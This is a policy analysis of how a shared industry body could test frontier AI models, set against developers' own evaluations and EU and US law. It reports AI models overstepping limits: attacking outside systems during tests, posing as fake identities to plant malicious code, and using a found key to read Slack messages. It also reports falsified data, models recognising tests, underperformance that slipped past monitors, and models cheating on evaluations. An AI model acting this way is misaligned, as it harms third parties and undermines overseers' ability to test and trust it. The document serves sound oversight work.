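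Credit rating agencies failed when they rated complex mortgage securities, as did Boeing when it certified its MCAS flight-control software. In both cases the hazard was newer and the methods were less settled. These cases are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often inspection of new hazards fails in general. But in each, people inside the company had seen signs of trouble that did not reach the investors or officials who relied on the approval.

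## Whether a shared body would find what developers miss

Outside testers have found problems in frontier models that the developers' tests missed, but most of those problems concern how models behave rather than their dangerous capabilities. In the best-documented comparison of tests for a dangerous capability, the developer found more than the contractor it had hired.

An outside tester makes a real discovery when it learns something about the model that the developer did not know. It may instead get a higher score only because it allowed more computing or counted answers differently, in which case the developer could get the same score by changing its own settings. Published results rarely show which has happened, because only the developer can say what it knew beforehand.

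### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. These were alignment tests, which look at what a model is inclined to do, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the other's public API, and each relaxed some of its external safety filters for the other.

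Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected, and that a simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most of the tests. Most of Anthropic's results are average scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, in which a version of Claude played the user. OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models and found that they refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy and resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak test, the difference between the Claude models and o3 disappeared once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

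Little of this seems to have surprised OpenAI, whose models were being tested. The company wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. But Anthropic's tests also covered some subjects that OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing by models. Neither company described a serious danger it had been unaware of, although companies have little reason to publicize one.

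The way the tests were run explains several of the results. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models with text-based tools it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6% of all conversations. On a test of subtle sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to their own set-up, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A tester unfamiliar with a rival's models made them look less able than they were, a mistake that would produce a false pass in a dangerous-capability test.

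Tests can also favour the models they weren't written for. OpenAI developed one set of conversations by probing its own models for weaknesses, then replayed them word for word to Claude. Claude did very well, which OpenAI had expected, since the conversations targeted other models. A shared body that collected every lab's tests and ran them unchanged would have the same problem.

Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and often need expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought publishing the tests would reach more developers. OpenAI wanted more standard testing software and said government institutes were particularly useful for this. A shared body could also do that work, and its staff would have time to learn how each company's models behave.

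### Where outsiders and OpenAI differed over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from several outside testers alongside the company's own. The results differ most clearly on whether the model keeps to the limits of its task.

OpenAI had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol produce the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, while another model simulated the tools' responses. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one of the flagged runs, Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

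UK AISI tested the same model before release and found more worrying behavior. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, so Astra could not reach real systems. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it invented identities to gain open-source developers' trust so that they would accept malicious code. On 28 September UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models had.

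Both results can be right, because the tasks were different. Ordinary coding work rarely gives a model a reason to attack a stranger's software. AISI designed its scenario to provide such a reason, after models had carried out similar attacks on real projects. OpenAI already knew about this kind of risk, since it had a related test with a planted server that the model was not authorised to attack. Still, AISI seems to have made a real discovery, because it found a common failure in a situation that OpenAI's replayed coding tasks hardly covered.

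It is less certain how far the result applies to real systems. In its written reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes because it had spotted a genuine mistake in the environment. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it has correctly worked out that they don't exist, the result is much less alarming. AISI did not know how far this explained the attacks and was running more experiments. It pointed out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described part of their surroundings as simulated before they acted outside their permitted limits.

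OpenAI's reassuring figures have a similar weakness. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed this awareness and still counted about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. Removing those tasks helps, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

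Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and could read its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the trial was so short and 50.6% of the samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting mentioned being tested. Apollo found no hidden problem, but it kept readers from making too much of a result that seemed to support OpenAI.

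### The developer that found more than its contractor

The evidence on dangerous capabilities suggests the opposite. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges, which it describes as using real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol solved 34. None of Astra's successful attacks was against a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

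OpenAI's Critical level for cyber depends on a model's ability to attack hardened systems. OpenAI could have argued from Irregular's results alone that Astra had not reached that level.

OpenAI's own experts tested fewer targets more intensively. They gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system, with source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections and told Astra to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

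OpenAI and Irregular probably got different results because Irregular tested without public internet access and the two teams used different targets. Still, they disagreed on the question that decides which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's staff gave the answer that was more inconvenient for their employer, which counts against the idea that a developer's staff always find less than they should. This is one case, and OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny at the time. A shared body would need similar time, computing power and expertise to do as well.

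In biology, OpenAI's tests and SecureBio's mostly addressed different questions. Astra scored below the provisional thresholds on all of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level. On SecureBio's tests, it set a record on one set of virology questions and scored slightly lower than Sol on two others. It also gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts were unsure that the approach was practical. These results don't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, but they give it a warning about something its own tests did not cover.

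### How METR's result depended on scoring

How a tester scores results can matter as much as who does the testing. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended greatly on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

A model's score can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 20. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 71% (50 of 70) if the tester drops the tasks it cheated on. The 50% may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills it didn't show, though skill at getting around a test's rules may itself be dangerous.

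In such a case, testers find that the model cheats by reading through what it did in each run. The choice among the three scores is a matter of convention. A shared body could apply the same convention to every lab, though publishing all three scores would be best.

### How access affects what testers find

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

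| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": testers send requests and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": testers also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | "White-box": testers can examine the model's internal workings and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

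Black-box testers can still learn a lot if the developer gives them a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. Refusals can hide a good deal of ability. On a set of questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48% before OpenAI adjusted for refusals and 63% after. Both scores were above OpenAI's expert benchmark of 36%, but if the benchmark had been 55%, only the adjusted score would have exceeded it.

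Helpful-only versions don't always score higher, so testers have to try both versions. Astra's ordinary version scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35 on one test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function.

Access to a model's written reasoning can help testers tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from real inability. AISI found from Astra's reasoning that it considered the limits of its task in every run of one subset and often ignored them anyway. Apollo could not compare how aware Astra and Sol were of being tested, because it never had access to Sol's reasoning.

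But this evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In passages of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch this. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. Even so, a tester who can read only what a model writes will find it harder to rule out a deliberate failure. This strengthens the case for white-box access, which developers are least willing to give.

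The time allowed for testing also matters. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers usually got days rather than weeks, and that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their longest category is more than 20 working days, which Hassabis's maximum of 30 days would just about reach. OpenAI's browser attack ran for 41 hours, which fits easily into a week. Fitting in the preparation as well, and the discovery that the first build was the wrong one, would have been much harder.

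### What a shared body would have, and what it might lack

A shared body could buy more computing power than most independent evaluators can. It could also borrow engineers who know each company's models. Such engineers would have prevented most of the tool errors in the 2025 exchange. But Charnock and colleagues warn that people who review several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An engineer on loan from a rival is the most obvious case. The usual remedy is to keep the teams apart, but then nobody can compare all the models side by side, and making that comparison is one of the main reasons for having a shared body.

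Astra's testers got much of the most important access. SecureBio, for example, had a helpful-only version before release, even though it is a non-profit with no power over OpenAI. An industry body would not automatically get more access.

A shared body would find it especially hard to get access to models that a lab uses internally and may never release. OpenAI, for instance, was running Astra as a coding agent inside the company before the launch, under special controls. It would also be especially hard to get details of training, which would show whether the model had been trained on something like the test. Six days after publishing its Astra results, OpenAI had to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

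A shared body might also lack secret information about real threats. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use such information to assess national security risks. An industry body could hire people with security clearance, but a government would still decide what to tell them.

The best outside findings on Astra came more from a new idea for a test than from having deeper access than OpenAI's own staff. A shared body could have new ideas too, which counts in its favor. But there is reason for caution about letting it replace other testers, because if every lab relied on one team, anything that team failed to think of would go untested in every model.

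### When models got out of their tests

Testing has itself caused harm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's agents. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two outside testers had found more cases of models trying to compromise other people's systems, sometimes successfully. Some of the year's incidents happened in tests run by a contractor that several developers use.

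UK AISI's case is the best documented. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. The 19 violations it reported in August came from 10 of those runs and involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI contained the activity about an hour after discovering it.

AISI had deliberately created the conditions that let this happen. It had switched on live internet access so that the models could download tools and work more as a human attacker would, and it had turned off Sol's cyber safeguards to measure what the model could do. The instructions listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. According to OpenAI, the instructions did not specify how the models were allowed to use the open internet. AISI regards this omission as a possible cause.

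AISI's later work with Astra suggests that this omission matters a great deal. When AISI rewrote the simulated task to rule out internet access more explicitly, attacks on outsiders fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. A common standard that required testers to state such limits would take almost no effort to follow, but it would not be enough. At a rate of 2 in 500, another 500 runs would still have about an 87% chance of producing at least one attack, so the network also has to block attacks that the instructions fail to prevent.

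The testers and developers responded mainly with tighter controls. Axios reported that AISI planned network controls and live monitoring. On 1 October, AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and promised to recommend controls to outside testers running riskier evaluations.

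These controls can make a test less revealing. Cutting off the internet protects outsiders but also removes tools that a real attacker would have. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access and saw no success against fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's experts allowed web access and did see success. Internet access may not explain the difference, but a body with strict containment rules would have to consider whether its rules were letting dangerous models pass. It could copy the useful parts of the internet into a closed network. That is safer, but the network is expensive to build and keep current, which is one of the better arguments for sharing the cost.

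### One well-guarded site or one valuable target

A central testing site could afford better security than a small contractor. Every lab would benefit from the faults it fixed but would also be exposed to any it missed. The incidents at the shared contractor are a small example, since its set-up affected more than one developer's models.

Theft raises a similar trade-off. Suppose five labs each send a model to a different tester, and each tester has a 2% chance a year of a breach in which its model is stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen in a year is about 10%. If a single body with the same 2% risk holds all five, the chance of any theft falls to 2%, but a breach would lose all five models. The average number of models stolen each year is 0.1 in both cases. The central body would reduce that average only if its own risk were below 2%, and it would attract more capable thieves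 than any of the five testers. Losing five frontier models at once could also do more than five times the damage of losing one, because the developers would have no safer model to fall back on.

The body could test models without holding them. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which testers work through a controlled interface while the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can give testers temporary accounts, limit what each person sees and record what they do. Some methods also let outsiders examine a model's inner workings without exposing its secrets, but these are still cumbersome for very large models. But the developer could still watch the tests, which is also a problem with using secret questions.

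Common rules for this kind of access can come from a body that doesn't run tests. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. It was part of a project for the British think tank RUSI that Google supported. Governments and independent evaluators could adopt such a framework as easily as SAFA could.

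Models may also learn to recognise a single testing site. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent inside a closed environment on its research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. If every frontier model were tested at the same site, traces of it could end up in later models' training data. To get reliable results, a shared body would have to keep changing how its test environments looked or let other organisations run some of the tests.

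The body's files would be worth stealing even without the models. Both OpenAI and Irregular found previously unknown flaws in widely used software while testing Astra, and they were still reporting these to the maintainers when OpenAI published its results. A body that tested every lab's models would collect many such flaws, along with a record of how each lab's safeguards had failed. It could delete the details of a flaw once the maintainers had fixed it, but it would have to keep its tests and much of the record on safeguards for later teams.

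## How the body's tests would fit with developers' own

Developers test a frontier model repeatedly while they build it, so a shared body would have to fit its tests around theirs. It could replace the developers' tests, repeat them, check how the developers did them, or run only those that developers can't run well. Hassabis seems to expect developers to keep testing, since his plan encourages them to publish technical details of their models and to pay for enough safety research. But he doesn't explain what the body would do with the developers' results, and the published accounts of SAFA don't cover this either.

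### Four ways to divide the work

If the body's tests replaced developers' own, an organisation with no product to launch would be responsible for the results. Labs would save money and have fewer chances to tilt the results. They would also have much less reason to employ people who can test for dangerous capabilities, and the body would have no developers' results to compare with its own.

Repeating a developer's tests costs more because two teams do the same job. It is worth the money if the body's team finds things the developer missed, which depends on how differently the two teams work.

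Checking a developer's tests would take the body less work than running its own. The Frontier Model Forum describes an optional practice called preregistration, in which testers write down their questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before they start. A checker who had that plan could see whether the developer had dropped a task or changed the scoring after a bad result. The Forum warns that testers often discover flaws in a test only while running it, so the developer may have changed the plan to fix a real flaw. The checker would have to read the records of many individual runs to tell the difference. If a fault affects 10% of runs, five records picked at random have a 41% chance of including an affected run, while fifty have a chance of more than 99%. Even then, the checker might not notice a weak attempt, because its records can look orderly.

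A body that ran only the tests developers can't run well would run secret tests, compare rivals' models, and hold trials in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help. The Forum thinks such trials may be too expensive to run on every model. It suggests running them periodically to measure risk across the field and applying the results to similar models. A shared body could run one large trial a year on a representative model. Each developer would use cheap automated tests to compare its new model with the representative one, and ask for a new trial if the new model scored much higher.

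Under this arrangement, a dangerous capability could go untested because the body and the developer each assume the other has tested for it. The Forum sees a similar risk inside companies, where spreading responsibility across teams can leave nobody accountable. A written list of who runs each test would prevent most such gaps, at least for known risks.

### Danger before the release date

Replacing developers' own tests with the body's would create a timing problem that more money would not solve. According to the Forum, a model that could help people with few resources to do harm mostly becomes dangerous once many people can use it, so testers can look for that ability shortly before release. Other abilities are dangerous earlier. A model that acts on its own may do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, and one that deceives people may undermine the tests. A model that would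 be valuable to a hostile government is a risk as soon as spies can steal it, which may be during training.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model in January, puts it to work on its own code in February and sends it to the body in May for release in June. If the model is inclined to break into other systems, it will have had three months to do so before the body sees it. The lab can't wait for the body's test results before deciding how closely to watch the model in February.

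Some developers therefore run light tests throughout training and look for sudden jumps. The Forum calls these leading indicators, and a few companies have begun building dashboards that show them in real time. A jump can lead to deeper tests, tighter security or limits on which staff may use the model. An unexpectedly low score can justify a closer look too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. A lab that ran light tests once a week for six months would complete 26 rounds before the body began its first.

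Developers also need test results to build safeguards. Engineers trying to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack have to find out which parts of the attack it can do, change something, and test it again. They may do this dozens of times, and an outside organisation with a queue of other models would be poorly suited to running these repeated tests.

If the body embedded evaluators in a lab, they could avoid some of these problems, but they would work alongside the lab's own testers, because someone at the company would still have to understand their findings and act on them the same day.

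### The duties that stay with developers

The law is also an obstacle to fully replacing developers' own tests. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks from developing, selling and using them. A provider can get outside help, but it remains responsible for meeting these requirements.

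A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter, which its drafters assumed would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign promise to run light tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose and justify in advance, such as a given amount of training computation or a change in who has access. They also promise to carry out a full assessment at least before the model goes on sale, and to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. A report that arrives a month before release would come too late for their decisions about whether to continue development.

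The code calls for outside evaluators "in addition to internal model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. A company can go without outside evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it can't find suitable ones after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

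An industry body might not count as one of these outside evaluators. The code defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A body that got a third of its budget from Google would have trouble meeting that definition when it tested Google's models. Adding members would reduce the dependence without ending it, and the definition makes no exception for small shares of funding. Google might therefore need another evaluator to meet the European code, even after the shared body had passed its model.

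Such a body could still do useful work under the code. Signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and equipment, and they do not have to repeat an assessment that is still valid. A developer could use the body's tools and results in its own assessment, as long as the developer took responsibility for the conclusion.

California's SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer's safety framework must cover catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Before deploying a new frontier model, the company must publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Mayer Brown, 2025).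 Companies can submit these summaries confidentially (text published by Sidley). An industry body that saw only finished models would have almost nothing to contribute to these summaries.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. Developers could hardly meet that deadline without staff who know what their models can do.

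### Two tests that miss the same danger

If developers have to keep testing, the body's tests are useful to the extent that they catch what the developers' tests don't. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that when a model has a dangerous capability, the developer's test misses it 30% of the time and the body's test misses it 20%.

| Situation | Developer misses | Body misses, of what the developer missed | Danger gets past both |
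|---|---|---|---|
| No shared body | 30% | | 30% |
| Independent errors | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Body reuses the developer's methods | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Body reuses the methods and the developer relaxes | 50% | 60% | 30% |

If the developer's tests miss 30% of dangers, the body's tests miss 20%, and their errors are independent, both will miss 6%. But a body that borrows the developer's prompts, tools and list of likely attacks will tend to fail where the developer failed. If it misses 60% of the dangers the developer missed, both will miss 18%. If the developer also makes less effort because it expects the body to catch any mistakes, and now misses half of all dangers, both will miss 30%, which is no better than before the body existed, even though everyone is now paying for two sets of tests.

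The body's overall miss rate would not show how often it misses the same dangers as the developer. In the 18% case, it can still miss 20% of all dangers, as before, if it misses only about 3% of those the developer caught. An outsider who saw only the 20% would think the system misses a third as many dangers as it does. To measure the overlap, somebody would have to hide a known ability in a trial model and see how often both teams missed it.

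The share of dangers that get past both tests returns to 30% only if both problems occur together. If the developer relaxes but the body's errors stay independent, 10% get past both, which is still far better than 30%. If the body borrows the developer's methods, the developer's lower effort also makes the body's test worse, because that test builds on poorer work. The last row of the table is possible only if the body's own miss rate rises from 20% to at least 30%. Independence therefore matters more in this example than keeping the developer diligent.

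But a body that refused all help from the developer would probably use the model badly, as OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes did with each other's models in 2025. The body could get most of both benefits by first planning and running its tests without seeing the developer's results, then reading the developer's methods and testing again with the best ideas from both teams. To discourage the developer from testing less carefully, the body could require it to submit its own conclusions before seeing the body's, and later publish how often the developer had missed something.

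A second test also brings more false alarms. Suppose each test wrongly reports a danger in 5% of safe models. If either report is enough to block a release and all errors are independent, the two tests together stop 9.75% of safe models. Among 100 models of which 10 are dangerous, the rule would stop about 9 dangerous models and 9 safe ones. Developers would soon learn that a blocked model was about as likely to be safe as dangerous, and would have good reason to dispute every result.

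Requiring both tests to detect a danger would cut the false alarm rate to 0.25%. But it would also let through 44% of dangerous models, more than the developer's test alone would, because a miss by either test would clear a model.

### Who prevails when the results differ

A success is stronger evidence than a failure, so the higher score should normally stand. To overturn it, the developer would have to show a specific fault, such as cheating by the model, a leaked answer or a network accidentally left open.

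A third check could correct many of the false alarms. In the illustration, suppose it cleared 80% of the safe models that the tests had wrongly stopped, but also wrongly cleared 10% of the dangerous ones they had caught. The number of safe models stopped would fall from about nine to about two per hundred, while the number of dangerous ones that got through would rise from 0.6 to 1.5. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the danger is, so the body might sensibly demand more evidence to clear a model stopped over pandemic weapons than one stopped over ordinary intrusions.

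Other disagreements concern what a result means. The two teams may agree that a model gave novices useful advice about growing a virus but disagree about whether the advice would remove a real obstacle. The teams can't settle that with a test score, so somebody needs the authority to decide. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers may separate the people who run tests from those who decide on a release, so that the testers don't face direct pressure from the project. Those who decide are usually formally responsible for accepting whatever risk remains.

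Under a voluntary scheme, that person would still work for the developer. The body could make overruling it uncomfortable by requiring a written explanation and publishing its own view beside the developer's. Under the compulsory version of Hassabis's plan, the body's view would prevail by default, so developers would need a quick way to appeal to people who had not run the disputed test. For close cases, the European code sensibly requires signatories to leave a safety margin that allows for, among other things, testers having failed to bring out everything a model can do. A disagreement between two competent teams is a good reason to widen that margin.

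### What to publish

The public would learn very little from a bare "pass". A useful report would state which version was tested, both teams' scores, the tools and computing budgets they used, and the risks nobody tested for. It would also describe any disagreement still unresolved when the model went on sale.

The laws already require some of this. California requires its report by the time of deployment. Signatories of the European code publish summaries of their risk assessments where needed to assess or reduce the risks. They give the EU's AI Office a fuller report, which includes at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. They also give it any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, without endorsing the contents. The office can ask for more samples and often should, since five are not many. A shared body could publish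 on the same timetable so that readers had its results and the developer's together.

When outsiders test a model already on the market, the code lets the company delay publication of the findings for up to 30 business days (six weeks) after learning of them, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would increase the danger. A newer model may have replaced the tested one by then.

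Models that fail and never go on sale are harder to deal with. Publishing the result would reveal an unreleased product and might show thieves which lab to attack. But a lab may keep using such a model internally, and its staff, other internet users and the government all have an interest in knowing that. The body could inform the government at once and publish later, when the developer has withdrawn the model or improved its own security.

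### When to test again

A pass applies only to the version tested, and developers often change their models. The European code gives a reasonable list of triggers for another assessment, including further training, access to new tools, more computing power when the model runs, a serious incident involving the model or a similar one, and a big improvement in test methods. If the trigger is a deliberate change, the company must finish the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, a better model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already been through the process.

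That last exception saves a lot of work. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a company that trains a small, a medium and a large model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can rely on that when it assesses the smaller models. A shared body could apply the same rule, but it would need to watch for small models with special training, which might be better than the larger model at something dangerous.

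The body couldn't repeat a month of tests for every minor update. It could run automated comparisons on each new version, which the Frontier Model Forum says take a few days, and do the longer tests only if the scores rose noticeably. It should compare each new version with the last one that had a full test. Suppose a rise of 5 percentage points triggers a full test, and a developer makes ten updates that each add 2 points. If the body compared each version only with the one before, the model would gain 20 points without ever triggering a full test. Comparing it with the last fully tested version would trigger one at the third update.

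Urgent repairs need an exception. A developer that discovers a way to bypass its own safeguards should be able to fix the flaw immediately and tell the body afterwards. The exception should cover only changes that make a model refuse or block more, because otherwise developers could describe almost any update as a safety improvement.

A new technique for getting more capability out of models affects every model on sale at once, so the body would have to decide which to re-test first. The obvious choice is the model that came closest to a danger threshold without reaching it. All the earlier passes would be in doubt for a few weeks, and the body should say so publicly.

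### What thirty days costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the lead on its capability index has lasted a median of about seven weeks. If a lab expecting a 49-day lead waited 30 days for a review while its rivals kept working, it would have 19 days of that lead left.

A 30-day review would delay a release by the full 30 days only in the worst case. The labs would also be running final tests of their own, and the two sets of tests could overlap. The Frontier Model Forum says that tests of specific skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, or longer if they turn up something worrying. If a lab would have spent two weeks on these tests anyway, a 30-day review that overlapped with them would add 16 days, and a shorter review would add less.

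If every leading lab followed the same rule, all their releases would move back by the same amount and the leader would keep its seven-week lead. Customers would wait longer for each improvement, and members would lose ground to companies outside the scheme. A member whose model was ready 25 days before a similar one from a non-member would launch five days after it. This gives SAFA's founders a commercial reason to bring in Meta and the larger open-model developers, whatever they think about safety, but it also gives those companies a reason to stay out.

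Epoch's index measures ability across many benchmarks, not sales, so a lab that loses the lead for a few weeks may not lose many customers. The lab can also use the model internally while it waits, so the delay hurts the lab less, but the review also does less to protect everyone else.

A lab might submit an unfinished version to get the review started sooner, then keep training it while the body runs its tests. The rules on re-testing would therefore have to apply from the day the lab submits the model, not only after release. A short check on the final version, perhaps two or three days of automated tests, would catch most large changes.

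The rapid turnover of leading models is also a problem for the body. If the leading model changes about every seven weeks and the body revises its tests every quarter, as Hassabis suggests, it will often be using tests it wrote with the previous one in mind.

### A pass used as a shield

A developer that passes a voluntary test will want to mention it, and after an accident could offer the pass in court as evidence of care. Following an industry's standard practice usually helps a defendant in an American negligence case, but it isn't a complete defence. In the best-known example, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to take an obvious precaution. A victim of an AI accident could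 make the same argument against a standard that the defendant had helped to write. The victim would need expert witnesses who knew how to test frontier models, though, and many of those people might work for the body or its members.

A pass could also protect a company from regulators. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes that SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had called its model safe could cite the pass as its reason for thinking so, even if the body had tested for only two kinds of danger.

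Outside court, the company could use the pass to answer journalists, customers and worried employees, and to tell legislators that compulsory tests were unnecessary. The pass would be most persuasive if nobody asked what the test covered. A voluntary scheme also lets a company choose which models to submit. If a lab releases five models in a year and submits only the three it feels sure about, it can truthfully advertise that every model the body examined passed.

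The pass may also be weak evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier illustration, where 10 models out of 100 are dangerous, about 3.4% of the models that pass the developer's test alone are dangerous. If a good second test makes independent errors, that figure falls to about 0.7% among models that pass both. If the body reuses the developer's methods and the developer takes less care with its own test, the figure is about 3.5%. In that case, the public sees two organisations agree that the model is safe, but has no more reason to believe it than when only the developer said so.

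The body could limit the misuse of its passes through its contract with members. Each pass could list the model version, the date and the risks tested, and could lapse when an update triggered another test. The contract could forbid members from advertising a pass without that information and require them to submit every model above the threshold. It could also bar them from offering a pass in court as proof of reasonable care, though an injured person who had not signed the contract might be unable to enforce that term.
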